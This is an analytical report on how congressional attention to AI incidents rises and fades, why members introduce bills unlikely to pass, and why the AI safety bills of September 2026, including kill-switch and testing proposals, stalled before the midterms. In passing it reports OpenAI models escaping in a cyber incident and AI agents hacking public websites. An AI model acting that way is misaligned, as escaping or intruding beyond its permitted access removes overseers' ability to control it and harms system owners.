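Fifteen days is too short for most bills to get through committee. A bill already on the calendar could use the time, though cloture would take up some of it in the Senate. This is Kingdon's point about having a proposal ready. If the incident happened at the start of a seven-week recess, like the House's in autumn 2026, both windows would close before members returned.

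A smaller incident, with a peak of 5, would give members 27 days to introduce bills but would never justify floor time. A larger one, with a peak of 20, would give them 69 days to introduce bills and 36 days to hold a floor vote. Doubling the peak from 10 to 20 adds 21 days to each, which more than doubles the time for a floor vote but lengthens the time for introductions by less than half.

Small incidents can add up if they come close together. Suppose an incident with a peak of 5 occurs every 30 days and adds to the attention left from earlier ones. The second would take attention to 6.8, briefly above the floor threshold. After several more, each incident would open the floor window for about eight days.

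The calculation assumes that the tenth scandal is as shocking as the first, whereas Downs would expect people to get bored. It also treats attention as a single number, although the public, the press and committee chairs may be interested in different things. Leaders' thresholds would depend on the bill and how close the election was. Attention may not fade smoothly either, since a trial or hearing can revive it. Jones and colleagues note that news coverage often follows what policymakers are doing, so Congress can prolong the attention it is supposedly responding to.

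Some dangers also last much longer than a single event. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) refined the concept of focusing events to deal with long-running crises. AI incidents may need similar treatment because they happen while AI systems are steadily becoming more capable.

### Is attention to AI fading?

Stanford HAI measures congressional attention by counting the witnesses at hearings on AI. There were 5 in 2017 and 18 in 2022. The number jumped to 131 in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, and was 102 in 2025.

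The figure fell 22% from 2023 to 2025. The congressional calendar is unlikely to explain the drop, since both years began a new Congress. But the 2025 figure was still more than five times the 2022 figure, so congressional attention jumped and then mostly stayed high.

Other measures of government activity did not fall either. The number of new AI bills was still rising in 2024. Federal agencies issued 58 AI-related regulations in 2025, compared with one in 2016, and Stanford HAI describes the pace as steady since a sharp rise after 2022. But the count includes any regulations that loosen rules, so it is a better measure of how active agencies are on AI than of how worried they are about it.

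These figures fit Downs's last stage, in which a problem gets more attention than before its discovery but less than at its peak. They also fit a series of separate shocks, each fading as the next begins. Researchers can't tell which is happening from annual totals, but they could from weekly data on news coverage or internet searches in the quiet periods between incidents. If repeated shocks are building on one another, attention in those periods should rise from year to year. If the public is getting bored, attention should level off or fall, and similar incidents should produce smaller peaks.

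Witness counts also measure public concern imperfectly, because committee chairs choose the hearings. The subjects of the hearings differ from those of the best-known incidents. Of the 283 witnesses at House hearings on AI from 2017 to 2025, 20 appeared at hearings on risks to users and their rights, compared with 49 at hearings on national security and defence and 36 at hearings on finance and economic policy. Some of the 60 witnesses at hearings on general AI governance may have discussed harms to users, but much of the growth in hearings probably had little to do with scandals.

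The mix of witnesses has also changed. Industry's share rose from 13% in the Congress of 2017–18 to 37% in the one that began in 2025. In Downs's third stage, people begin to see what a solution would cost, and AI companies have good reason to explain those costs to Congress. Stanford HAI's simpler explanation is that private companies now build most of the leading models. The share from civil society and other groups also rose, from 26% to 38%, so companies did not simply crowd out their critics. The shares from government and universities fell.

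Downs's conditions suggest that particular AI harms will fade from view more easily than AI as a whole. Sexual deepfakes and deaths linked to chatbots directly affect a small minority, while many people benefit from the technology involved. But AI does not meet his condition that a problem be unexciting, because companies keep releasing products that people want to try and talk about. Each release gives the press a reason to cover AI again, including its dangers. Attention to a particular scandal could therefore follow Downs's curve closely while attention to AI in general stayed high. This would not help the sponsor of a bill that dealt only with that scandal much, unless the bill became part of a broader one.

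Public interest took a long time to fade even in the environment, the issue that prompted Downs's article. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows complained that the media exaggerate each new danger, then look for doubters and finally drop the subject. She had watched this happen to the environment twice. But by her account, the excitement after the first Earth Day in 1970 lasted almost a decade. If interest in AI lasted as long after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, it would continue into the early 2030s.

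## Why do legislators introduce bills that are unlikely to pass?

Attention to an incident often fades before a bill could get through Congress, and experienced members know this. They introduce bills anyway, partly because doing so takes little effort and can help them even if the bill fails. Some sponsors are also preparing for a better chance of passage, which may come years later.

### What an introduction costs and what it earns

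Introducing a bill mainly takes the time needed to draft it. Members face few other limits on how many bills they introduce or on what subjects, according to *Policy Dimensionality and Sponsorship Patterns*. In 2023 and 2024, the average House member sponsored nearly 23 bills, and the House produced less than one law for every two members, as Volden and Wiseman (2025) report in *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*. Marco Rubio, then a senator, introduced 251 bills, two of which became law.

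The classic account of what members gain is the political scientist David Mayhew's *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), which describes three things members do to win re-election. "Advertising" means spreading their name in a favourable light while saying little about issues, for example by sending letters of congratulation. "Credit claiming" means persuading people that the member personally got the government to do something they wanted, such as building a dam. "Position taking" means publicly stating a judgement on something people care about, in a speech, a vote or a newsletter.

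Mayhew thought members of Congress would struggle to claim credit for major laws. Each member is one of 535, and most voters can't easily check who did what. If a member claimed to be responsible for a law to curb inflation, hardly anyone would believe it. Taking a position avoids this problem because voters can judge the position without knowing how Congress works. One House member told an interviewer that voters had taken no notice when he said he had sponsored a bill. They cared that it might help people, so he began to stress his support for the bill rather than his sponsorship.

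Mayhew was unsure whether introducing a bill counted as credit claiming or position taking, but on balance he classed it as position taking. He quoted a member of Congress who introduced about 60 bills a year and could say, when pressed, that he had tried, which he called "the perfect answer". Mayhew suspected that voters gave such claims about as much weight as they deserved.

On this account, introducing a chatbot bill after a teenager's death immediately shows worried parents where a senator stands. If a committee chair then ignores the bill, the senator has still taken the position and can blame the chair.

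Simas, Kistner and colleagues (2025), in *Credit Claiming and Accountability for Legislative Effectiveness*, tested how people respond to such messages. In their first experiment, 1,000 people read social media posts by fictional state representatives. Compared with advertising or partisan posturing, taking a position improved a representative's ratings about as much as claiming credit did.

The second experiment, with 1,380 people, used more specific claims about bills or money for the district. Both kinds of claim made representatives seem more effective than a plain statement of position did, but only claims about money also made people more satisfied with the representatives. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers accounted for whether the participant and the representative shared a party.

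Two of the four posts about bills said only that the representative had introduced one, and the other two said that a bill had passed. The experiment therefore can't show how much more voters value passage than introduction. Real members do present introductions as achievements. "Introduce" and "cosponsor" were among the words most typical of their credit claims about policy.

Few voters see any of this. Simas and colleagues estimate that only 1% to 5% of constituents follow their member on social media or get the member's newsletter. They found that more effective lawmakers claimed credit more often, but members who claimed more credit were no more popular. Effective lawmakers also do no better in general elections, although their earlier draft cites evidence that ineffective lawmakers are at some disadvantage in primaries.

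The small audience is a problem for Mayhew's account too, since a position that nobody hears about wins no votes. But he also pointed to interest groups that watch Congress closely and can help or hurt a legislator. In the 1960s, postal unions followed the committees that handled postal workers' pay and gave money and volunteers to friendly legislators. Child safety groups and AI companies could play a similar role today.

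### Why a doomed bill can persuade voters

A messaging bill is one that members introduce mainly to show where they stand. If it is easy to introduce and has no chance of passing, voters have little obvious reason to be impressed. *Message Legislation and the Politics of Virtue Signaling* (Gibbs, Crosson and Cameron, 2021) uses a mathematical model to explain why they might be impressed anyway.

In the model, a voter wants to change a policy but doesn't know whether her representative is a "zealot", who cares about it as much as she does, or a "slacker", who doesn't. No bill can pass now, but one might after the next election. A zealot can prove his commitment by introducing more doomed bills than a slacker would find worthwhile.

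The voter notices what her representative does with probability *ζ*. She re-elects someone she believes to be a zealot with probability *p*, a known slacker with probability 1 − *p*, and a representative she knows nothing about with probability 1/2. Sending the message therefore raises the chance of re-election by *ζ*(2*p* − 1).

If *ζ* is 5% and *p* is 60%, the gain is one percentage point. If the representative values the seat at 5,000 hours of work, that gain is worth 50 hours. At 20 hours a bill, a slacker might introduce two bills but not three, which would take 60 hours. A zealot will introduce three because he cares enough about the policy to accept the extra ten hours. This may help explain why House Republicans kept trying to repeal President Barack Obama's health law while he could still veto a repeal.

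An incident could greatly change these numbers. If it raised *ζ* to 10% and *p* to 70%, the gain would be four points, worth 200 hours, and a convincing signal would take ten bills. These figures are invented, but the increase follows from the theory. In *Virtue Signaling*, Gibbs and Cameron (2020) expect more message bills when legislation is highly visible and voters strongly dislike current policy, and also when the member faces a strong primary challenger.

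Gibbs and colleagues tested the theory using estimates of the ideological positions of 1,007 bills introduced in five Congresses up to 2016. They counted a bill as hopeless if someone whose agreement it needed would prefer existing policy. Most of the bills were hopeless by this measure. Minority-party members were especially likely to sponsor hopeless bills on subjects tied to local jobs. At the highest levels of local importance, the probability that they would sponsor such a bill on a given subject was nearly 20%, compared with almost zero normally.

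The sample covers only bills on which interest groups took a position, so it may not represent the thousands of others. Legislators can also sincerely want a bill to pass even when it has little chance. In five consecutive Congresses, Representative Rob Woodall introduced a bill to replace the federal income tax with a sales tax, and he may have wanted it very much even though he didn't sit on the committee that writes tax law.

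It is also unclear how directly voters influence these choices. *Do Constituents Influence Issue-Specific Bill Sponsorship?* found that local employment was related to the bills members sponsored, but that constituents' own priorities had no consistent direct effect.

### Bills that parties expect to lose

Parties have their own reasons to spend time on bills that are unlikely to pass. *Insecure Majorities* (2016), by the political scientist Frances Lee, argues that the parties behave differently when either could win control of Congress. Before 1980, both saw the Democrats as the natural majority, which made cooperation easier. Since then they have spent more money, staged more roll-call votes and produced more partisan messages, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Frances E. Lee Is Dissecting American Politics*.

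Lee distinguishes this rivalry from ideological disagreement. She told the Los Angeles Review of Books in *Partisan Conflict Separate from the Policy* that candidates in close races are not necessarily further apart ideologically than others, but their campaigns are usually nastier. Rivalry and ideology are hard to separate as causes in practice, because the parties also moved apart ideologically after 1980.

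Under Lee's definition, one party must support a message bill and the other must oppose it. Many AI bills don't fit, since both parties have members who want to act against sexual deepfakes or protect children from chatbots. Her account applies better to AI bills that split the parties, although close competition can also make a party reluctant to give the other side a success.

Jeremy Gelman studied bills that majority leaders bring to a vote even though everyone involved expects them to fail. He summarised his book *Losing to Win* (2020) in Good Authority's *House Democrats are sending dead on arrival bills to the Senate*. He identified 226 such bills between 2003 and 2012 and found that leaders used them most when they hoped to win Congress and the presidency at the next election. His earlier article, *Rewarding Dysfunction* (Gelman, 2017), counted 270 such bills for the same years, which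 suggests that the total depends considerably on judgement.

Gelman studied campaign advertisements and the scorecards interest groups use to rate members, and found that groups allied with the majority used doomed bills to praise its members more often than opposing groups used them to attack those members. The bills also brought members more political benefit than bills that could pass.

Such votes can lead to laws later. House Democrats passed the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act under President George W. Bush, and it was among the first bills President Obama signed. Most bills that fail at first never become law, but Gelman argues that an early vote lets a party settle its internal disagreements and gives a bill a much better chance once the party controls the government.

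Gibbs and colleagues found no clear rise in message bills from minority members whose party seemed likely to win their chamber. The two results are compatible, because Gelman studied which votes majority leaders chose to hold, while Gibbs and colleagues studied which bills individual members introduced. Most AI bills never reach the floor, so Gelman's findings apply to few of them. The findings may become more relevant from January 2027, because Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will be preparing for a presidential election.

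### Introductions as legislative work

Sponsors also introduce bills to associate themselves with an issue, develop expertise or give a committee a text to start negotiating from. Mayhew described how Senator Warren Magnuson took up consumer protection after nearly losing his seat in 1962. The near-defeat drew Magnuson to the subject, but he later became a national leader in consumer legislation.

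Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman measure such work with the Legislative Effectiveness Score. They track each member's bills through five stages: introduction, action in committee, action beyond committee, passage by the chamber and enactment. At each stage they separate commemorative, substantive and especially significant bills. They weight the resulting 15 figures and combine them so that the average member scores 1. A sponsor also gets credit when a large part of a bill becomes law as part of another bill.

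By this measure, some members who seem to have failed are among the most effective. Volden and Wiseman give these figures for 2023 and 2024:

| Member | Bills introduced | Became law alone | Became law inside other bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rep. Joaquin Castro (D) | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Rep. Don Bacon (R) | 59 | 0 | 11 or 12 |
| Sen. John Cornyn (R) | 107 | 7 | 12 |
| Sen. Gary Peters (D) | 152 | 15 | 10 |

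Castro belonged to the minority party and held no chairmanship, yet a third of his 30 bills became law in some form. None was signed under his own name, so an observer who counted only bills that were would have thought all 30 were symbolic.

Elections can also encourage legislators to advance bills. Volden and Wiseman report that senators are more effective in the Congress before they face re-election than at other times. This suggests that voters and donors reward more than the positions legislators take, though party leaders may also help vulnerable colleagues get something passed.

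Tracy Sulkin tested whether candidates work on the issues they campaign on. She compared the television advertisements of 391 House and 84 Senate winners from 1998 to 2002 with the bills they later introduced or co-sponsored, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *News flash*. On 14 of 18 issues, members who had campaigned on the issue were significantly more active on it. Members in safe seats followed through more than vulnerable members, which counts against the view that electoral fear drives most introductions.

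But Sulkin measured introductions and co-sponsorships, so a messaging bill would count as keeping a promise. Her results suggest that members care about the issues they advertise, but they don't show how hard members try to pass anything. In *The Legislative Legacy of Congressional Campaigns* (2011), she argues that one bill can serve both electoral and policy goals, and that it is difficult, if not impossible, to classify individual bills as one or the other.

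*Outcome-Consequential Campaigning* (2024), by Volden, Wiseman and Mackenzie Dobson, found that more than a third of new House members since 2000 had used bipartisan language in their campaigns. Its analysis of what these members later achieved suggests that the language was more than posturing.

### How to judge whether a sponsor is serious

Before a bill's outcome is known, an observer can still estimate how hard its sponsor is trying to pass it. The most informative signs are sacrifices that would be worthwhile for the sponsor only if the bill advanced.

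Negotiation with opponents is probably the best sign that a sponsor wants a bill to pass. A sponsor who weakens a liability clause to win over a sceptical chair may anger allies and lose a good slogan, which makes little sense if the aim is only to take a position. Negotiations are often private, but changes between versions of the text can reveal them. An extreme first draft proves little because it may be an opening offer, which, as Gelman points out, is different from a bill meant to fail.

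Sponsors from both parties are also a good sign. Volden and Wiseman cite research showing that bipartisan lawmakers are much more effective, even when their party holds the majority. But adding a name is easy. In 1973, 76 senators backed a measure linking Soviet trade to Jewish emigration, and one told a reporter that there was no political advantage in not signing. A co-sponsor who argues for the bill in committee is a better sign than a long list of names.

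A seat on the committee that handles a bill gives its sponsor a chance to move it forward. Seven of the ten most effective House Republicans in 2023 and 2024 chaired a committee or subcommittee. But holding such a seat reflects a member's power as much as their intention, and a junior member without one may still be entirely serious about passing a bill.

Detailed drafting, such as naming an agency, defining terms and funding enforcement, is some evidence that a sponsor is committed to a bill, but staff can reuse an old text in an afternoon. Sulkin found that candidates whose advertisements gave detailed plans were no more active on an issue later than those who merely said they cared about it. Bills may differ from advertisements, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a detailed bill has a committed sponsor.

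A companion bill is even weaker evidence. In the civil liberties section of Steptoe's tracker, at least 10 of the 12 proposals with companion bills had not moved past introduction by August 2026.

Peters sponsored the Digital Defense Content Provenance Act of 2023. Provenance means information about where a photo or video came from, which becomes more useful as AI makes fakes easier to produce. Peters belonged to the majority, chaired the Senate's homeland security committee and sat on its armed services committee, which writes the defence authorisation. He had been the most effective Senate Democrat in both previous Congresses. He also worked with Republicans, who co-sponsored every bill of his that became law on its own in 2023 and 2024 except two naming post offices.

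These signs pointed to a serious bill with a plausible route into law, and Congress put much of its text into the defence act for 2024. It is an easy case, though, because it comes from a list of successes. Even for Peters, 127 of 152 bills failed to become law, either on their own or as part of another bill, so his reputation alone was not enough to judge this one. The test is harder to apply to bills introduced shortly before an election, such as the AI bills of September 2026, because even a serious sponsor has had little time to negotiate.

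## Why did the AI bills of September 2026 not pass before the election?

When alarm about AI reached Congress in September 2026, the House had about a week of business left before the November election and the Senate had about three. The Speaker and the president opposed new restrictions, and the senators who wanted a law could not agree on what it should require. These obstacles were probably more than enough to stop the bills, so it is hard to tell how much the election mattered.

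### From the warnings to the recess

That month the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor its rival OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that several other current and former employees of the two companies spoke out at about the same time.

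Some senators were already working on a bill. On 10 September, Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that members of both parties might introduce it as early as the following week. A day later, she reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) that they were arguing over how far it should go. She still considered it the most likely route to a law that year.

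On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the industry had to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day, and Elon Musk added his support, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Rahm Emanuel, President Obama's former chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he had never seen an industry ask for regulation before.

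Congress returned on the Monday for a brief session before members left to campaign until mid-November (Shutt, 2026, *Congress returns before midterms, but no action expected on AI*). Until the weekend before, most of Washington's AI debate had been about data centres' electricity use, according to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026). Now Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted to slow AI development to avoid a catastrophe, while Trump called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

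On Tuesday, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked congressional leaders in a letter for a vote on their bill to test advanced AI. On Wednesday, Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate for unanimous consent to advance his bill, which would require a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. Senator Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked the request by objecting.

Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. He didn't, and by Friday 18 September the House had gone home early and would not return until after the election (McDaniel, 2026, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*).

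The Senate stayed about two weeks longer. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), published as the Senate's last week before the election began, Congress could plausibly pass only one AI measure in time, a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the negotiations had stalled and that senators might not even introduce a bill before the election. The bill had been a week away on 10 September, and the talks stalled despite prominent public warnings about AI.

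### What the bills would have done

The House and Senate had dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The table covers the proposals that drew the most attention as responses to the warnings.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Furthest stage before the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Sens. Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | Set up an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI | In the Senate Commerce Committee |
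| AI Emergency Button Act | Sen. Kennedy (R) | Require a kill switch that the company controls | Unanimous consent refused |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Reps. Lieu (D) and Moran (R) | Require a kill switch and let the government order its use | Introduced in the House |
| Superintelligence ban | Sen. Sanders (I) | Outlaw artificial superintelligence | No date for a vote |
| Thune–Klobuchar draft | Sens. Thune (R) and Klobuchar (D) | Make companies report serious risks and plan for them | Not yet introduced in late September |

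At least three of the five bills predated Coxon's resignation. Hawley introduced his, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (US Senate, 2025), on 29 September 2025. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced theirs in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped in a cyber incident. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar had got an earlier version of their bill through committee in the previous Congress. So the September warnings mostly revived existing bills. In Kingdon's terms, Congress had noticed a problem and had proposals ready, but the politics were still unfavourable.

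Hawley's bill had been pending the longest. It would direct the Energy Department to test advanced AI systems and assess the risk of serious incidents, including loss of human control. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally and he wanted to make sure it continued, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

Hawley's position in the Senate was weak, though. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, which he doesn't sit on. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists two co-sponsors, and only one of the committee's 28 members had signed on. Its chair, Ted Cruz, was helping Thune and Klobuchar with their rival text. Hawley and Blumenthal's letter cited recent cases of AI agents hacking into public websites, which they said had removed any doubt about the danger, but this gave them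 no more influence over Cruz.

The two kill switch bills differ on who would decide when to use the switch. Kennedy's bill would leave that decision to the company. Under the Lieu–Moran bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office. A company that defied a shutdown order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model and used at least a minimum amount of computing power to train it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

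That revenue threshold would partly address Paul's complaint about Kennedy's bill, because it would spare most of the products he was worried about. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul worried that an open-ended mandate would reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into prescription analysis. He might still have objected to letting a federal department order a private company to shut down its product, so better drafting probably wouldn't have won him over.

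Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, but Kennedy declined because he thought another study would cause further delay. *John Kennedy's AI 'kill switch' bill killed by Rand Paul* (Touchberry, 2026) described the episode as the latest in a series of failed attempts to advance AI legislation. The bill could still go through committee or get an ordinary floor vote, but Paul's objection blocked the only route quick enough to pass it before the election.

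Kennedy had told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill before the election would be impossible and that the lame-duck session would probably be no better. He thought his own idea was the only one with any chance in the near term, and said he did not know whether anyone would object. Because his request had so little chance, it could have been mainly a way to take a position. A sponsor who sincerely wanted the law also had reason to try it, since it took almost no floor time and an unopposed bill would at least have reached the House.

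The Thune–Klobuchar draft had the most powerful sponsor, since Thune decides what the Senate takes up. It would require AI companies to report serious risks from the most advanced ("frontier") models and produce plans to deal with those risks. Kight (2026), in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, described two disputes with Democrats. The draft let companies choose whether to have a model tested before release, but Democrats wanted testing to be compulsory. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted to let the Commerce Department write rules, which Thune feared would give the executive branch too much power.

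*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report of a much tougher Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, allow the government to block unsafe models and override state AI laws. This may have been another version of the same bill. If so, the negotiators disagreed widely, since Thune was still describing voluntary testing nine days later.

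### The reasons each side gave

Besides using the word "hoax", Trump claimed in his posts that he already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and said that China would do nothing to hold AI back. He objected partly to Congress acting at all, so a milder bill might not have satisfied him.

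Trump may have been more flexible in private. Thune had spoken to him a few weeks earlier and told Kight that Trump was "not really dug in". Thune said Trump disliked the public "paranoia" and preferred to let companies work out for themselves how to secure their systems. Thune had a reason to present Trump as persuadable, because he wanted support for his own bill. But he had heard Trump's views directly, and the public posts were written for a campaign.

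Johnson thought the fears of human extinction were overstated. He said companies could regulate themselves and slow down if they wished, but the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. That argument applied to Sanders's ban, and perhaps to Jeffries's call for a slower pace, but not to a testing programme or a reporting requirement, because neither would stop development.

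Self-regulation was also harder to defend in a week when several chief executives had said the whole industry should slow down. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, so it can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone while refusing to slow down first. Johnson told reporters that Congress "may need to do something", but added that existing guardrails and corporate responsibility were a big part of the answer and that Congress was not the expert on AI.

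Senate Republicans were less hostile. Thune said Congress had "a job to do" but should use a light touch. Thom Tillis, who was retiring, rejected Trump's description of the risk as a hoax and suggested that companies first design their own rules, some of which Congress could then write into law. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, said he saw no solution far enough along to get a vote and mentioned the short work period and other priorities. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that AI got little discussion at their policy lunch that Tuesday.

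Cantwell, by contrast, wanted strong federal standards and independent testing, and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal one. Around the beginning of October she published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On the same day, a House Democrat floated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The two plans added to the number of proposals while the Senate talks were stalled.

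These positions only partly follow party lines. Touchberry (2026) reported in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* that Democrats generally wanted heavier regulation than Republicans, but that members also disagreed widely within each party. Kennedy and Paul are both Republicans, and Lieu, a Democrat, worked with a Texas Republican on a bill that would give Homeland Security new powers.

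The two chambers therefore stalled for different reasons. The person who controls the House floor did not want to act, while the Senate counterpart had his own bill but lacked an agreement that could win over enough Democrats to reach 60 votes.

### How the election made it harder

Most obviously, the election used up time. Opponents can force two cloture votes, one on taking up a bill and one on the bill itself, which together take about seven session days.

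If the Senate had started on Monday 14 September and met every weekday, it could have passed a contested bill on Tuesday 22 September, but the House had left by then. Starting in the House was barely possible. The House could have passed a bill by 18 September under a special rule, and the Senate could have passed it on the 29th, a few days before its own recess. But the Senate would have had to accept the House's text unchanged, and no committee would have had time to examine it first.

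The shortage of time was also partly a choice, since Johnson could have kept the House in session or called members back. But Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of a broader AI bill, told Kight and colleagues that he doubted more weeks in September would lead to a law. He had as much reason as anyone to want the extra time, so his doubts suggest that supporters saw other obstacles.

An approaching election also makes leaders wary of votes that divide their own members. A vote on AI regulation would have forced Republicans to choose between President Trump, who called the danger a hoax, and voters who were worried about it. The Express Tribune ran a headline that week about a poll in which most Americans saw a risk that AI could destroy humanity. If there is no vote, members can express concern in interviews without opposing Trump on the record. Tillis was freer than most to contradict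 him because he was not running again.

None of the Republican leaders gave this as a reason, and leaders rarely would, so the evidence for it is indirect. Republicans were keen to act on the part of AI policy that united them, reassuring voters that data centres would not raise their electricity bills. Johnson's leadership team planned a House vote on 15 September on a bill about this, the Ratepayer Protection Act, and Thune was open to a Senate version. So the leaders could find floor time in the same short session for an AI-related bill that they thought would help their candidates.

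Campaign money may have made a vote on AI safety look even riskier. In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Leading the Future, a group of political committees opposed to strict AI regulation, was starting with more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety bill. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both figures are early commitments, not the total each side spent.

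With well-funded groups on both sides, a recorded vote either way could attract hostile advertising, but it is much less certain that this risk changed what members did. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. In roughly three out of four cases, the contributions had no significant effect or appeared to have the opposite of the expected effect. But those studies looked at direct contributions and at votes that took place, mostly before independent groups could spend without limit, so they can't rule out that the threat of such spending keeps a bill from getting a vote.

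AI was also rarely the main issue of the campaign, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). People can think a danger is real and still vote on prices or health care. If they did, a member who helped pass an AI law in September would have gained little from it in November.

### Was it worth waiting?

A party that expects to gain seats may prefer to wait for a better law. Lieu, a Democrat, had privately suggested to his party's leaders that they create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House, according to Solender.

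Whether a Democratic senator should wait depends on her chance of getting a better law later. Suppose she values the law she wants at 10 and Thune's draft at 4, with no law worth 0. Let *p* be the chance that the draft becomes law if she supports it now, and *q* the chance of getting her preferred law later. If she waits, her expected value is 10*q*. If she supports the draft, it is 4*p* + (1 − *p*)10*q*, because she can still try for the better law if the draft fails. Supporting the draft adds *p*(4 − 10*q*), so she should support it whenever *q* is below 40%, however small *p* is.

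In September, *q* depended on the election and then on the president. If the senator thought Democrats had a 70% chance of winning both chambers and, if they did, a 30% chance of getting a strong AI law past Trump, *q* was 21%. That was below the threshold for waiting, so she should have taken Thune's draft. If she valued the draft at only 2 because it relied on voluntary testing, the threshold would fall to 20% and waiting would be slightly better.

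The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out that agreeing to a weak text can make it harder to ask for a strong one later. It also assumes that passing the weak law would end any chance of the strong one. If Congress could strengthen the law afterwards, there would be even less reason to wait. If the draft overrode state laws, it would be less valuable to a senator whose state had strict ones. Still, the prospect of winning seats was a weaker reason to wait than it looks, because Trump would keep his veto until January 2029.

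There is also no direct evidence that Democrats were stalling. Klobuchar was trying to recruit Cantwell and Chris Coons of Delaware as co-sponsors, and Cantwell's demands matched her earlier statements about a light-touch approach.

### Laws passed around elections

Congress still makes laws in election years. Bills that members introduce early need time to get through committee, and the approaching end of a Congress forces members to decide on the rest.

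Most of the laws enacted late in the 118th Congress came after the campaign. PolitiFact and Roll Call's figures for 2024 imply about two new laws a week between late March and 23 October, and about 16 a week from then until the Congress ended in January. This is only one Congress, and it was unusually unproductive before its final weeks. Some of the late laws had also passed one chamber months earlier. But the pattern suggests that a bill stuck in September has a better chance in December if it is already well advanced.

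An outgoing majority can pass contested laws too. Democrats lost the House in November 2010, and in the following weeks Congress repealed the ban on openly gay people serving in the military. The First Step Act of 2018, which shortened some federal prison sentences, is a closer parallel to the AI bills. It divided Republicans, and the Senate majority leader, Mitch McConnell, put off a decision until after the election, in which Republicans lost the House. Trump endorsed a revised bill in mid-November, the Senate passed it 87 to 12, and he signed it on 21 December.

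The election had delayed the First Step Act without defeating it. The president's support then gave McConnell a reason to schedule a vote he had been avoiding. But the First Step Act had advantages the AI bills lacked. The House had already passed a version in May 2018, and supporters had spent years negotiating over the subject. In September 2026 the leading Senate proposal on AI had no bill number.

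### Was the calendar decisive?

Congress can pass a major law in the weeks before an election. The bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and President George W. Bush signed a $700 billion rescue of the financial system on 3 October, a month before the election. The House had rejected the first version by 228 votes to 205. The Senate then added a new version to an unrelated House bill and passed it, and the House approved it two days later.

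In 2008 the president and the leaders of both parties wanted a law, and they could point to collapsing share prices to show reluctant members the damage delay would do. Warnings about what AI might do came with no comparable evidence. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, told the Associated Press that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". Solender observed that the parties now cooperate most often in response to crises, and gave the gun safety law of 2022 as an example. Biden signed that law in June of an election year, a month after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas.

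These cases suggest that leaders can overcome a short calendar when they want to. Hawley's bill, by contrast, had time but not the leaders' support. It spent almost a year in the Commerce Committee before Coxon resigned, including many weeks when no election was close, and its sponsors were still asking for a vote in September.

Opposition from Trump and Johnson would probably have been enough to stop a strong AI safety bill even in a non-election year. Johnson could refuse to schedule it in the House. If it passed anyway, Trump could veto it, and a Congress controlled by his party was unlikely to override him. The short time left before the election would probably have been enough on its own too, because there was so little agreement on a text.

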